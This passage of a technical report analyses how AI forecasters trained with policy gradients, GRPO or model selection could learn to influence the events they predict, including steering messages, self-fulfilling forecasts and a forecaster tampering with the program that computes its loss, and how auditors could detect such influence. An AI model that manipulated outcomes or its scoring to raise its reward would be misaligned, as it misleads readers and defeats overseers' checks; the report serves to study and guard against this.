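A developer can also break the link on purpose. Oesterheld and colleagues connect stop-gradient training to decoupled approval, a method from Uesato and colleagues that samples the action an agent takes independently of the action it evaluates. A forecasting version would draw two forecasts independently, publish one and score the other. The average update would then be twice the gap between the event's average probability and the mean forecast, with no term for the forecast's influence on the event. Common training programs that sample a group of forecasts per question and subtract the group's average reward from each reward may or may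 not come close to this arrangement, depending on the setup.

### Influence without a gradient through the outcome

Choosing supervised updates does not settle the matter. Hudson lists four ways in which a forecaster could come to exploit its influence even though nobody deliberately runs a gradient through the effect of its forecasts. (An ordinary policy gradient could count as a fifth, since it includes that effect whether or not anyone intends it.) They differ in how much they depend on exploration:

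- **Search inside the model.** A model might consider several possible forecasts, estimate the score of each and output the best. This requires no trial in the real world if the model has already learned from, say, accounts of past bank runs how depositors react to bad news. It could even find an all-or-nothing effect that it has never produced, as long as the right output is among those it considers.
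- **Selection among models.** Developers may train many models and keep those with the best scores, or customers may stay with the forecasting firm whose forecasts come true most often. This does need exploration, but the variety comes from differences between models or firms and not from sampling within one model. For marginal influence, ordinary differences are enough. For a rare action, some model has to take it first.
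- **Generalisation from historical data.** On events that have already resolved, a model that tries to match the event and a model that tries to get a high score behave identically. They may diverge once people read the forecasts. Exploration during training is irrelevant here, because no training forecast had any influence to discover.
- **Building models by some process other than gradient updates.** Here the answer depends on the process. Evolutionary search needs variation, as selection does, whereas a planner that engineers program by hand would not.

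The exploration argument is about what training can strengthen, so it applies to selection and to evolutionary search. It has little bearing on a model that searches over its own forecasts or happens to generalise badly. Hudson's list shows that these routes are possible, not that they are likely, and a forecaster that learns to match events may well keep matching them.

Selection can also undo the effect of a stop-gradient without anyone noticing. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a developer who tries many versions of a training algorithm and keeps the one whose forecasts earn the highest total score. Even if each version uses only supervised updates, the comparison rewards influence, because each version's total depends on events that its own forecasts helped to produce. Krueger and colleagues have studied this problem experimentally.

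### Does supervised training remove self-confirming predictions?

Dai (2019) argued in the Alignment Forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that supervised training eliminates self-confirming predictions. The post describes a design in which the system answers every question, and a random draw then selects some answers for training. Nobody sees the selected answers until the outcome is known and an automated program has calculated the loss. People can read and use the rest.

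Alex Turner objected that the program calculating the loss is itself a physical system, which a capable enough forecaster might tamper with. Paul Christiano replied that gradient descent would not optimise for such tampering, and that the concern was really about inner alignment, meaning whether a trained model pursues the goal that its training rewarded. Dai accepted this at first, but then saw that even a model that does try to reduce the distance between its answer and the true outcome could do so by changing the outcome. A safe model would have to act as if it had no effect on the outcome, which Dai called a "rather unnatural kind of agent".

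Another commenter, Ofer, described a learning algorithm that randomises all of a model's parameters whenever it fails a task and leaves them alone whenever it succeeds. If the algorithm runs for long enough, it should produce a model whose behaviour makes it succeed at every future task, including by arranging for easy ones. Dai answered that gradient descent works differently, because each update reduces the loss on the current task and so discourages doing worse on that task to do better on later ones. Ofer agreed, but thought the argument might still apply to evolutionary algorithms. Hudson's list has the same division between selection and gradient updates. Dai later added a note to the original claim about supervised training, saying that Dai's view had changed.

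The claim combines two conditions, supervised updates and secret training answers, which have different effects. Supervised updates remove the influence part, and with it the reward for pushing an event towards certainty. They still allow self-confirming predictions, because a fixed point can be one. For example, if publishing a 90% forecast of a bank run frightens depositors enough to make the chance of a run 90%, that forecast is stable under supervised training. Keeping the training answers secret rules this out. If nobody sees a forecast before the event, the response curve is flat, so even a policy gradient has no influence part to follow.

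Secrecy is harder to guarantee when there are several forecasters. A commenter on Dai's post imagined different groups that each hide their own system's training answers but make their random draws separately. For example, a newspaper might hide its 40% forecast for the bank while a rival with a very similar system publishes 40% the same morning. Depositors react to the rival's number, and the newspaper then trains its system on an outcome that a nearly identical forecast helped to cause.

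## Several sampled forecasts scored against one event

Near-identical forecasts can also come from a single model. Developers who trained language-model forecasters in 2025 and 2026 usually had the model answer each question several times and scored all the answers against the same outcome. The training program then compared each score with the group's average. If one answer changes the outcome, every score in the group changes, so the comparison may remove some or all of the reward for influence.

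### Eight forecasts per question

The standard method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model produces K rollouts for a question, and GRPO assigns each one an advantage, a number that determines how much training raises or lowers that rollout's probability. In the original version, the advantage is the rollout's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

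Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, used Dr. GRPO to train GPT-OSS-120B, a publicly available language model. If S(p, y) is the score of forecast p when the outcome is y, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = S(pᵢ, y) − (1/K) Σⱼ S(pⱼ, y),

where the sum runs over all K rollouts. The outcome y is the same in every term. Suppose three rollouts put the chance of a bank run at 20%, 30% and 40%. Under the Brier reward, a quiet month gives them advantages of about +0.057, +0.007 and −0.063. A run gives them −0.143, +0.007 and +0.137. Training therefore moves the model towards the lower forecasts after a quiet month and towards the higher ones after a run.

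The training run had 200 steps, with 32 questions per step and 8 rollouts per question, for a total of 51,200 forecasts. The questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, and the model saw only articles from before each question's cutoff date. The researchers repeated the run with five different proper scoring rules as the reward. On 965 held-out questions, training with the Brier reward lowered the Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165 and the calibration error (the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) from 0.110 to 0.057. Training with the logarithmic score lowered the Brier score about as much and the calibration error further, to 0.043. The main comparison used one run per rule, so small differences between the rules may be due to chance.

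Other forecasting models in 2026 learned in much the same way. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) developed the procedure for building questions and hiding later information, and improved the Brier score of a 32-billion-parameter model by 27%. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) let the model search the web during each rollout and filtered out anything published after the cutoff. Training made a single pass through about 2,100 Polymarket questions, in 33 steps of 64 questions with 8 rollouts per question. Calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the trained model finished marginally ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, a much more expensive model, on the same questions.

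The training events in the GPT-OSS-120B run and in the work of Afifi and colleagues had already resolved, as in *AlphaBet*, so no choice of baseline could have rewarded influence on them.

### Questions that are still open

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on events that had not yet happened. At 20:00 each day, their system collects 500 questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether Dallas's highest temperature will be between 84 and 85°F. The model must search the web at least once before it answers, and it produces four rollouts per question. The system stores these until 20:30 the next day, when it looks up the outcomes, fills in the Brier rewards and updates the model. It discards questions whose outcomes it can't find by then, about 36% over five days of observation.

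Three small models trained this way for eight days. Their accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from day to day on the same 500 questions.

The program only stores these forecasts, and even publishing one would not affect the weather in Dallas. Forecasts about markets or politicians could affect their outcomes if the same system also served the public.

None of these training papers measures whether forecasts influenced outcomes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls for training sets of more than 100,000 questions and lists self-fulfilling predictions among the challenges. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that published forecasts can affect outcomes in domains such as markets, but finds that existing evaluations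 do not yet establish such effects. For now, the effect of group training on influence can only be calculated.

### What subtracting the group's mean does

The usual justification for subtracting the group's mean is that it reduces noise without changing the direction of the average update. Ye and colleagues prove that, for proper scoring rules, the subtraction only multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/K. Their proof assumes that the outcome does not depend on the forecasts. This report's own calculation, below, drops that assumption.

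Suppose the simple normal model draws K forecasts and the newspaper publishes their mean, p̄. The response curve is a straight line with slope α.

1. Because y is either 0 or 1, y² equals y, and the Brier reward for forecast pᵢ is −pᵢ² + 2pᵢy − y. The final term is the same for every rollout, so subtracting the group's mean removes it. The outcome now enters the advantage only through 2y(pᵢ − p̄).
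2. The update to μ is the group's average of Aᵢ(pᵢ − μ)/σ². Since the advantages sum to zero, p̄ can replace μ here. The update simplifies to 2(S²/σ²)(y − p̄) − M/σ², where S² is the variance of the forecasts around p̄ and M is the average of (pᵢ − p̄)³.
3. Readers see p̄ before the event, so y averages f(p̄). For normal draws, M averages zero, and S² averages (1 − 1/K)σ² whatever the value of p̄.
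4. Because f is a straight line, f(p̄) averages f(μ).

The result is

average update = 2(1 − 1/K)(f(μ) − μ).

This is the accuracy part, slightly scaled down. The influence part, (2μ − 1)α, drops out, though a single-rollout policy gradient includes it. With eight rollouts the scaling factor is 7/8, so the forecast ends up at a fixed point, where supervised training would also take it.

The same result holds if the newspaper publishes one rollout at random. The event's probability is then the average of f(pⱼ) over the group, which equals f(p̄) again if f is linear. If f is curved, the average gains terms proportional to the curvature and to σ², but none proportional to the slope. With a spread of five percentage points, these terms are at most a few thousandths unless f bends sharply.

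The earlier event, with a fixed point at 70% and a slope of 0.1, illustrates the cancellation. With a single rollout, a forecast of 73% would score 0.0024 higher on average than one of 67%. Suppose instead that seven of eight rollouts forecast 70%, the eighth forecasts 73%, and the newspaper publishes the mean. The event becomes slightly more likely, which raises all eight average scores by nearly the same amount. The eighth rollout still scores about 0.00088 below the others on average because its forecast is too high. Had it forecast 67%, it would have scored below them by exactly as much, so the average update pushes forecasts neither up nor down.

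*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves a general theorem that explains this. It covers any reward that depends on the whole group and treats the other members symmetrically. For such rewards, GRPO counts a response's effect on its own reward minus its average effect on the other members' rewards. When the newspaper publishes the mean, a small rise in one forecast changes every rollout's average score by (2μ − 1)α/K per unit through the event. Because this change is the same for every rollout, the subtraction leaves zero.

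Training runs have followed the theorem closely. In twelve runs with a nine-billion-parameter model, Gao and colleagues calculated in advance how often the model would choose each of four answers after training, and the summed error was at most 0.018. The rewards in these runs encouraged varied answers and had nothing to do with forecasting, so the results support the theorem but not its application to influence.

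Hudson proposes a similar comparison as a safeguard. Predictors that compete for accuracy in a zero-sum game have no incentive to influence which action a decision-maker takes. In Hudson's toy experiments, models trained this way did not learn to exploit their influence even when the environment rewarded it. Zero-sum training also removed existing exploitation faster and more completely than removing the incentive did. GRPO's advantages also sum to zero, although its developers subtract the mean only to reduce noise. The resemblance is limited because a rollout can gain from influence that the rest of its group fails to anticipate.

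### One rollout with a steering message

In an example of all-or-nothing influence, an event has a 70% chance, and seven of eight rollouts forecast 70%. The eighth forecasts 95% and contains a message that would raise the chance to 95% if readers saw it. The newspaper publishes the full text of one rollout.

| Published rollout | Event's probability | Average score of the steering rollout | Average score of each other rollout | Difference |
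|---|---|---|---|---|
| The steering one | 0.95 | −0.0475 | −0.1100 | +0.0625 |
| Any other | 0.70 | −0.2725 | −0.2100 | −0.0625 |

If the newspaper publishes the steering rollout's message, that rollout scores better than the others by 0.0625, the square of the gap between 95% and 70%. If the newspaper publishes another rollout, the message has no effect, and the steering rollout scores worse by the same amount because its forecast is 25 points too high. A steering rollout that forecasts 95% therefore gains on average only if its chance of publication exceeds one half. If the newspaper picks one of eight rollouts at random, the steering rollout scores about 0.047 worse on average, and training makes such rollouts rarer.

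With a policy gradient that uses one rollout per question and a separate baseline, the steering rollout would score −0.0475 where an ordinary one scores −0.21, a lead of 0.1625. In the group, the lead is only 0.0625 even if publication is certain, because the event has become easier to predict, which raises the other rollouts' scores by 0.10. A rollout in the group that contained the message but still forecast 70% would have no lead.

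The threshold of one half depends on how high the forecast is. With random publication, the message raises the event's probability by 25 points one time in eight, or about 3 points on average. A rollout that contains the message and forecasts 73% is therefore slightly more accurate on average than the others, and leads them by about 0.001. Any forecast between 70% and 76.25% gives it some lead. Centring on the group's mean therefore leaves some reward for steering, but the largest in this case is less than a hundredth of the single-rollout lead.

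How the newspaper chooses what to print matters more. If an editor always picks the most confident answer, the newspaper prints the steering rollout every time, and that rollout leads by the full 0.0625. If the newspaper prints only the average of the eight numbers, readers never see the message.

The disadvantage also reverses once steering is common. If m of the eight rollouts contain the message and forecast 95%, they outscore the ordinary ones by 0.0625(2m/8 − 1) on average under random publication, which is zero when m is four and positive above that. When most of the group steers, another rollout has usually raised the event's probability, so an honest 70% forecast is too low and loses points. Group comparison favours whichever behaviour most of the group already shares, much as supervised training settles at whichever fixed point is nearby. It makes steering hard to start by chance,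 but would not remove it from a model that already steered most of the time.

### Where the cancellation fails

The cancellation needs a shared outcome and a baseline taken from the rollouts that share it. For an event with a fixed point at 70% and a slope of 0.1, the average updates lead to these forecasts when the spread is narrow:

| Rollouts and outcomes | How the program computes the advantage | Final forecast |
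|---|---|---|
| One rollout, one outcome | Separate baseline | 72.5% |
| Eight rollouts, one outcome | Group's mean | 70% |
| Eight rollouts, one outcome | Separate baseline | 70.3% |
| Eight rollouts, one outcome each | Group's mean | 72.5% |
| Eight rollouts, one outcome | Effect on the group's total reward | 72.5% |
| Eight rollouts, one outcome | Group's mean and standard deviation | Near 100% |

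The rows with eight rollouts and one outcome assume that the newspaper publishes the mean or a random rollout.

Methods other than GRPO often use a separate baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for example, trains a second model to predict the reward and subtracts that prediction. With eight rollouts and one outcome, each rollout then gets credit for its own effect on the event but not for its effect on the other seven scores. One eighth of the influence part remains, which is enough to move the forecast from 70% to 70.3%.

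Ordinary forecasting tests would not reveal this difference. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained a small language model to predict the results of gene-editing experiments that were already complete, so no prediction could affect them. Calibration error was almost the same for PPO (0.038), GRPO without the division (0.036), and a method that subtracts the mean of the other rollouts' rewards (0.040). That last method is equivalent to GRPO's centring multiplied by K/(K − 1), so it cancels influence too.

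Separate outcomes restore the influence part in full. Suppose a developer does not want to wait a month for each bank and builds a simulator instead. The simulator runs the month eight times, with simulated depositors reading a different forecast each time. Each rollout's reward now depends only on its own forecast, and the group's mean is an ordinary baseline. The average update becomes

(1 − 1/K)[2(f(μ) − μ) + (2μ − 1)α].

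The steering message from the earlier example would lead by 0.1625 in such a simulator, since it changes only the event it is scored against. The same can happen without a simulator when forecasts concern individual users. A fitness app might give eight people with the same profile different forecasts of their chance of finishing a training plan, then score each forecast against that person's result.

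A developer could also restore the influence part of the gradient while fixing a different problem. Gao and colleagues found that GRPO discards much of the reward for giving varied answers. Their corrected method, Team-GRPO, credits each rollout with its effect on the whole group's reward. When all the forecasts in a group share one outcome, that group reward includes the benefit every rollout gets from a more predictable event. Team-GRPO would therefore follow the full gradient, including the influence part.

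Asymmetric sampling causes a smaller failure. Forecasts near 0 or 1 tend to have a long tail on one side, which makes the group's variance correlate with its mean. Under the same update rule, a term proportional to α then remains. For eight rollouts, a slope of 0.1, a spread of five points and a fairly strong skewness of 1, this term is about 0.001, compared with 0.04 for the influence part of a single-rollout policy gradient at 70%. Its direction follows the longer tail, so it doesn't consistently push events towards certainty.

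Dividing by the group's standard deviation has a much larger effect, which occurs even if nobody reads the forecasts. Near an honest forecast of 70%, rewards vary across rollouts more than twice as much when the event fails to happen as when it happens. Dividing by that variation shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. By the formula that Ye and colleagues derive, the program then updates the model as if the event's probability were about 84%. This effective target rises with the forecast. When the sampled forecasts are close together, the average update is proportional to 2f(μ) − 1, which is positive whenever the event is more likely than not.

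Bereket and Leskovec observed this in a synthetic test with known true probabilities. With the division, the model gave the highest allowed forecast to every category with a true probability above 50% and the lowest to every category below it. In the gene-editing task, the division raised calibration error to 0.292. Ye and colleagues likewise found that it steadily worsened probability scores on news events, while the share of correct top answers stayed about the same.

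In the 70% example, a forecast near 100% raises the event's probability to about 73%, because the response curve still applies. The forecasts would become just as extreme if nobody read them, even though the forecaster would seem to be pushing the event towards certainty to improve its score. Han and colleagues cite the original GRPO, which includes the division. If they kept it, extreme forecasts from their models would be poor evidence of learned influence, although calibration error in their runs fell over the eight days.

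## How many episodes a small influence takes to learn or detect

Luck alone changes the score of a 70% forecast by 0.4, far more than the reward for a small influence. Whether a real training run responds to that reward therefore depends on the number of episodes, where each episode is one published forecast and its outcome.

### The noise in one update

Take the simple normal model with its mean μ at a fixed point q. A sampled forecast is q + d, where the random deviation d has standard deviation σ, and the event follows a straight response curve with slope α. The baseline b is the average reward of an honest forecast, −q(1 − q). Subtracting it from the Brier reward leaves

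r − b = (2q − 1)(y − q) + 2d(y − q) − d²,

and multiplying this by d/σ² gives the update to μ.

The information about influence is all in (2q − 1)(y − q). After a deviation of d, y − q averages αd, and d² averages σ², so this term adds (2q − 1)α to the average update. That is the influence part of the gradient. The same term also supplies most of the noise, with a variance of about (2q − 1)²q(1 − q)/σ², because the outcome is largely random whatever the forecast. Averaging over n episodes divides the variance by n. The signal then equals the noise (one standard deviation) when

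n = q(1 − q)/(σ²α²).

The stake 2q − 1 cancels because it multiplies the signal and the noise alike. What remains is the number of outcomes needed to notice a change of σα in an event's frequency. With σ = 0.05 and α = 0.02, a typical deviation in the forecast moves the event's probability by a tenth of a percentage point. For an event with a 70% chance, the formula gives these numbers of outcomes:

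| Slope α | Spread of 2.5 points | Spread of 5 points | Spread of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 840,000 | 210,000 | 52,500 |
| 0.1 | 33,600 | 8,400 | 2,100 |
| 0.3 | 3,700 | 930 | 230 |

These figures are slightly too low because they leave out the noise from the terms 2d(y − q) and −d², which don't affect the average update here. With a spread of five points, including that noise raises 210,000 to about 250,000 and 8,400 to about 10,000. The terms matter much more near a forecast of 50%, where the stake is small and the signal shrinks with it without a matching drop in their noise.

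A forecaster would correct large, ordinary errors long before it learned anything from a slope of 0.02. If the forecast is wrong by 0.1 and nobody reads it, the average supervised update is 0.2 and its variance is 4q(1 − q), so the signal matches the noise after about 21 outcomes. With eight rollouts per question and group centring, this takes about 27. A policy gradient with one rollout and a constant baseline is noisier because luck changes its reward in proportion to the stake, so it needs about 150 outcomes if the forecast is 60% and about 820 if it is 80%.

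*Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator* (Han and Yang, 2026) studies the variance of an update divided by the square of the true gradient, which equals n. For simple control problems with normally distributed actions, it shows that this ratio can grow without limit as the spread of the actions shrinks. The ratio also typically rises as training approaches the best policy. A forecaster has both problems. As its forecast moves from 70% towards the best report of 70.4%, the accuracy part of the signal increasingly cancels the influence part, while the noise stays the same. Halfway there, the signal is half as large and n is four times as large.

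Training also narrows the spread of the forecasts, since those far from 70% in either direction score worse. At α = 0.02 and a spread of five points, the pressure to narrow the spread exceeds the noise in that pressure after about 4,000 outcomes. The forecasts are therefore likely to become less varied well before the forecaster learns to use its influence, and halving the spread quadruples the number of outcomes it needs to learn this.

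Larger training steps don't help, because they make the forecast jump around more. Keeping the jumps within the 0.4-point distortion that influence rewards requires steps so small that the forecast needs about 125,000 outcomes to cover most of the distance.

### Eight rollouts are not eight episodes

The policy gradient run on GPT-OSS-120B described earlier produced 51,200 forecasts, but with eight rollouts per question, these covered at most 6,400 outcomes. Even if those events had still been open and one forecast per question had been published, the run would have had fewer than the 8,400 outcomes it needed at a slope of 0.1.

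*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv et al., 2026) proves that independent, zero-mean noise in rewards leaves the average policy gradient unchanged, and that the extra variance falls as the number of rollouts grows. When eight rollouts each forecast the same event, the noise in their rewards isn't independent, because the same lucky or unlucky outcome affects all eight. Readers see only one of the eight forecasts, so the outcome also doesn't show how they would have reacted to the other seven.

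With a separate baseline, extra rollouts make influence harder to learn. If the newspaper publishes the mean of eight rollouts, or one at random, the influence signal falls to an eighth, but the main source of noise falls that far only in variance, not in standard deviation. By the formula, the training run then needs eight times as many events, or about 1.7 million at α = 0.02. Subtracting the group's mean instead removes the signal entirely, so no number of events is enough.

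Two banks hit by the same panic can still count as two episodes for measuring the slope, as long as the random deviations in their published forecasts are independent. The calculation becomes more complicated if forecasts for one bank also frighten the other's depositors.

The 210,000 outcomes can come from many different questions, because a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. If most forecasts are partly self-fulfilling, the outcomes of many different events reinforce the same tendency to move forecasts away from one half, and their signals add up during training.

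Pooling works less well when the model can't tell different kinds of influence apart. Suppose 60% of its questions have a slope of +0.1 and 40% have a slope of −0.1, with similar stakes. The average signal for a habit that applies to all of them is then equivalent to a slope of 0.02, so learning the habit takes 210,000 outcomes instead of 8,400. If the model can distinguish self-fulfilling forecasts from self-defeating ones, it needs about 8,400 outcomes of each kind.

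The live system described earlier finds outcomes for roughly 320 questions a day. If it published and trained on one forecast per question, it would reach 8,400 episodes in under four weeks but would need nearly two years to reach 210,000.

### When rewards barely differ

Noise is not the only obstacle. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the average policy gradient for a question must be small if the model's likely outputs all earn nearly the same reward. Their bound is

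gradient size ≤ 6Lγ × (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3).

L is the maximum output length in tokens, the word fragments a language model produces one at a time. γ measures how strongly a small change in the model's parameters can alter the scores it gives to possible next tokens. Shifting probability among the likely outputs achieves little if they are equally good. The bound holds even if a much better output exists, as long as the model hardly ever produces it.

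The theorem assumes a fixed reward for each output, but a forecast's score also depends on the event. Since the average gradient depends only on each forecast's average score, the relevant standard deviation is that of the average scores across forecasts. For a single 70% forecast, the randomness of the outcome alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 0.18, which averaging over outcomes removes. For forecasts with a five-point spread, influence with a slope of 0.02 then gives the average scores a standard deviation of about 0.0004, compared with about 0.01 for an ordinary error of ten points.

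This only partly fits the exploration argument, because it confirms that small influence produces a small gradient but not that the gradient is zero. The bound is also loose. For a rollout of 1,000 tokens it multiplies γ by 6,000, so it is of little use for estimating the actual speed of training.

Razin and colleagues ran an experiment to separate slow learning from poor exploration. They trained small networks on three classification tasks with few enough labels to calculate the exact average gradient. For some examples, they rewarded a label that earlier training had made very unlikely. Policy gradient training failed to reach a high reward on these examples in a reasonable time, even though the exact gradient accounted for every label. Supervised training succeeded quickly. They also proved that, in a simplified linear model, the time a policy gradient needs grows at least as fast as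 one over the square of the initial reward spread, while supervised training needs time proportional only to the logarithm of that quantity.

Real datasets showed a similar pattern. Three of the seven text-generation datasets contained many examples with low rewards and almost no variation in reward. A short period of supervised training fixed the problem, while higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied outputs did not. On one dataset, after supervised training with 1% of the examples and 40% of the usual steps, policy gradient reached 96% of the reward it achieved after full supervised training.

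Adam, a common optimiser, rescales each batch's gradient, but a question with a tiny gradient still contributes little next to the others in its batch. Influence with a slope of 0.02 would likewise contribute little in a batch that also contains ordinary forecasting errors of ten points. On a 70% question, the accuracy part of the gradient is 0.2 for a ten-point error, while the influence part is 0.008.

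*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that low reward variance limits the higher derivatives as well as the gradient, so a small gradient cannot suddenly grow. The minimum time to achieve a given improvement scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum ten times longer. The result assumes exact gradients, so it does not account for the additional noise from individual outcomes.

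For right-or-wrong rewards, *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) gives a simpler upper bound on the gradient under group training, proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards within a group. *MMR1* (2025) proves a lower bound on improvement. One suitably small training step raises the expected reward by at least an amount proportional to the reward variance, provided the squared gradient is itself at least proportional to that variance. This condition fails in the simple normal model when μ is at the best report, because scores still vary with the sampled forecast but moving μ either way no longer helps. A large variance can also reflect luck, so anyone who used it to pick the most instructive questions for a forecaster would tend to pick uncertain events, whether or not forecasts influenced them.

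### What an auditor needs

An auditor can measure influence directly by adding a small random number to each published forecast and checking whether events happen more often when the number is positive. Auditors usually do this by regressing the outcomes on the added noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the estimated slope has a variance of about q(1 − q)/(nσ²). Its standard error equals α when n = q(1 − q)/(σ²α²), which is the same formula as for training.

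Learning an influence and detecting it take a similar number of episodes because both rely on estimating the same slope. In the policy gradient update, (y − q)d/σ² estimates the slope from a single episode, and the update multiplies this estimate by the stake. Policy gradient training in effect runs the auditor's regression without reporting the result. A developer who records every forecast and outcome has the data to find a common pattern of influence at about the time when training could learn it. But the auditor has to look for the right pattern, and an average over self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts may hide both.

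The developer may not need to add noise, because sampling already makes rollouts differ. To detect influence, the developer can check whether outcomes correlate with the difference between the published forecast and the model's average forecast for the same question, estimated from the unpublished rollouts. A plain correlation between forecasts and outcomes wouldn't show influence, because any good forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen more often.

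A sample in which the signal only matches the noise is also too small for a reliable audit. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the auditor needs about eight times as many outcomes, or roughly 66,000 at α = 0.1 and 1.6 million at α = 0.02. Adding noise with a standard deviation of five percentage points to an honest forecast worsens its average Brier score by about 0.0025, which is more than the forecaster could gain from influence at either value of α.

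### Randomised and observational tests

Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, 2014) developed the noise method for systems whose predictions feed into one another. They measured the effect of today's noise on tomorrow's prediction instead of on an event. The variance of their slope estimate is the natural variance of tomorrow's prediction divided by nσ². For a yes/no outcome, the natural variance is q(1 − q). They also showed how to reduce the estimate's variance by subtracting what the auditor could already predict. This helps when questions differ widely, but it cannot remove the randomness of an event whose probability the auditor already knows.

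Their pilot used a classifier from a live search engine and about 100,000 historical records, half to fit the classifier and half to simulate feedback. They created the feedback with half a dozen rules that raised certain input features after high predictions. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 in log-odds, or about two percentage points at a predicted probability of 70%. Over five simulated periods, the method recovered the general shape of the feedback, including a jump at a point they had specified in advance. The pilot showed that the method could find an effect of that size in realistic data, but it did not show whether the search engine had such an effect, because the feedback was artificial.

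Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, use a coin flip. Their procedure assigns each case a prediction of "yes" or "no" at random, waits for the outcome and applies a chi-squared test, a standard test of whether two groups have different frequencies. If the event's probability is a₀ after "no" and a₁ after "yes", the number of cases per group is

N = 3.84 × [2(a₀ + a₁) − (a₀ + a₁)²]/[2(a₀ − a₁)²].

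When the two probabilities are close, the total number of cases needed across both groups is 3.84 times the number given by the earlier formula, with σ equal to half the distance between the two published forecasts. The factor is 1.96 squared, because the test requires a signal of 1.96 standard errors instead of one. If the published forecast is either 65% or 75%, chosen at random, detecting the effect would take about 32,000 cases at α = 0.1 and 806,000 at α = 0.02. Even then, the test misses the effect about half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the threshold as above it.

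By publishing 0% or 100% at random, an auditor could reduce the number of cases needed from 806,000 to about 8,000, if the response curve were straight over the whole range. Nobody should do that with bank runs, and Gower-Winter and Krempl note that random predictions may be too costly or unethical in areas such as healthcare. They call the combinations of probabilities that an auditor cannot tell apart with a given budget "regions of indistinguishability".

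Their case study used records from a fashion website that had randomly placed recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page. Placement stood in for the prediction and a click for the outcome. In the full data, placement had a detectable effect for menswear (p = 0.014) but not for womenswear (p = 0.87). The test detected the menswear effect in about 52% of random samples of 100,000 records, but in only about 9% of samples of 10,000. The effect was tiny and clicks were very rare. Because a position on a page isn't a forecast, these results show how hard such an effect is to detect, not how readers respond to probabilities.

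Influence is sometimes measurable without deliberate randomisation. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) train a second model to predict outcomes from the original information and the published prediction. They prove that this method generally cannot identify influence if the original prediction is a fixed function of the same information. A high forecast and a failing bank may go together because of the bank's accounts, the forecast's influence, or both, and the data cannot show which.

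They give three conditions under which it can work. The predictions may contain randomness. They may depend on the information in a more complicated way than the outcome does, so that the second model can separate the prediction's effect from the information's. Or they may come in discrete steps. If a newspaper rounds to the nearest ten percentage points, a bank at 34.9% gets a published 30% and one at 35.1% gets 40%, although their underlying risks are almost equal. Without randomness, the method must also assume that the effects of the information and the prediction add together.

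The tests used census data on income, typically 200,000 records, with simulated influence. Including the prediction as an input to the second model increased its errors under a new forecaster when none of the conditions held, but reduced them to about the level of a model trained on the new forecaster's own data when at least one did. Small amounts of randomness and moderate samples were enough, but the sample-size test used a slope of 0.5, and a slope of 0.02 would need 625 times as much data, other things being equal.

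Hardt proposes using retraining to measure the influence. If the outcome depends on a stable component plus a constant multiple of the deployed prediction, the multiple can be calculated from two rounds of retraining. For example, a forecaster starts at 60% for events with a fixed point at 70% and a slope of 0.02. The events happen 69.8% of the time, so the retrained forecast is 69.8%, and the next round gives 69.996%. The forecast moves by 9.8 points and then by 0.196, and dividing the second change by the first gives 0.02.

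The proof assumes that the frequencies are known exactly. Distinguishing a change of 0.196 points from sampling noise takes about 109,000 outcomes in each round, or 219,000 in total, close to the 210,000 from the formula. Hardt also shows that the method fails if the environment changes between rounds. If runs became 0.2 points more common for an unrelated reason, the estimated slope would roughly double. Adding random noise to the forecasts within a single round avoids this problem, because high and low forecasts are then made under the same conditions.

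### Measured effects of published forecasts

The most direct tests have been of election forecasts, and their results conflict. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) reports experiments in which probabilistic forecasts made people more certain of the result, confused many of them and reduced turnout. According to Pew Research Center's *Use of election forecasts in campaign coverage can confuse voters* (2018), very high and very low forecasts reduced voting in an economic game. That resembles the formula for complacent voters, but people may decide differently on election day than they do in a game.

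In field experiments, researchers give people information before a real election and then check whether they vote. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, randomly showed people polls indicating either a close race or a comfortable lead before the 2010 elections for US state governors and, on a much larger scale, in 2014. In 2010 people changed their beliefs about the race, but those beliefs did not affect turnout, and the 2014 experiment also found little relationship. The researchers caution that the strength of this evidence depends on assumptions about how much the polls changed beliefs. Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024), in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, found that such messages did raise turnout. They argue that some earlier experiments compared messages about closeness with messages about something else, which may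 confuse the effect of closeness with the effect of wording.

These studies measure turnout, whereas α measures the change in a candidate's chance of winning. Converting between them requires an assumption about how uncertain the result is. If a favourite has a 70% chance and the final margin follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of five points, each point of margin changes the favourite's chance by about seven percentage points. A slope of −0.02 means that raising the published forecast by ten points lowers that chance by 0.2 points, which is equivalent to losing about 0.03 points of margin. If only the favourite's supporters respond, this happens when about one in 1,700 of them who would have voted stays home. For a slope of −0.1, the proportion is about one in 350.

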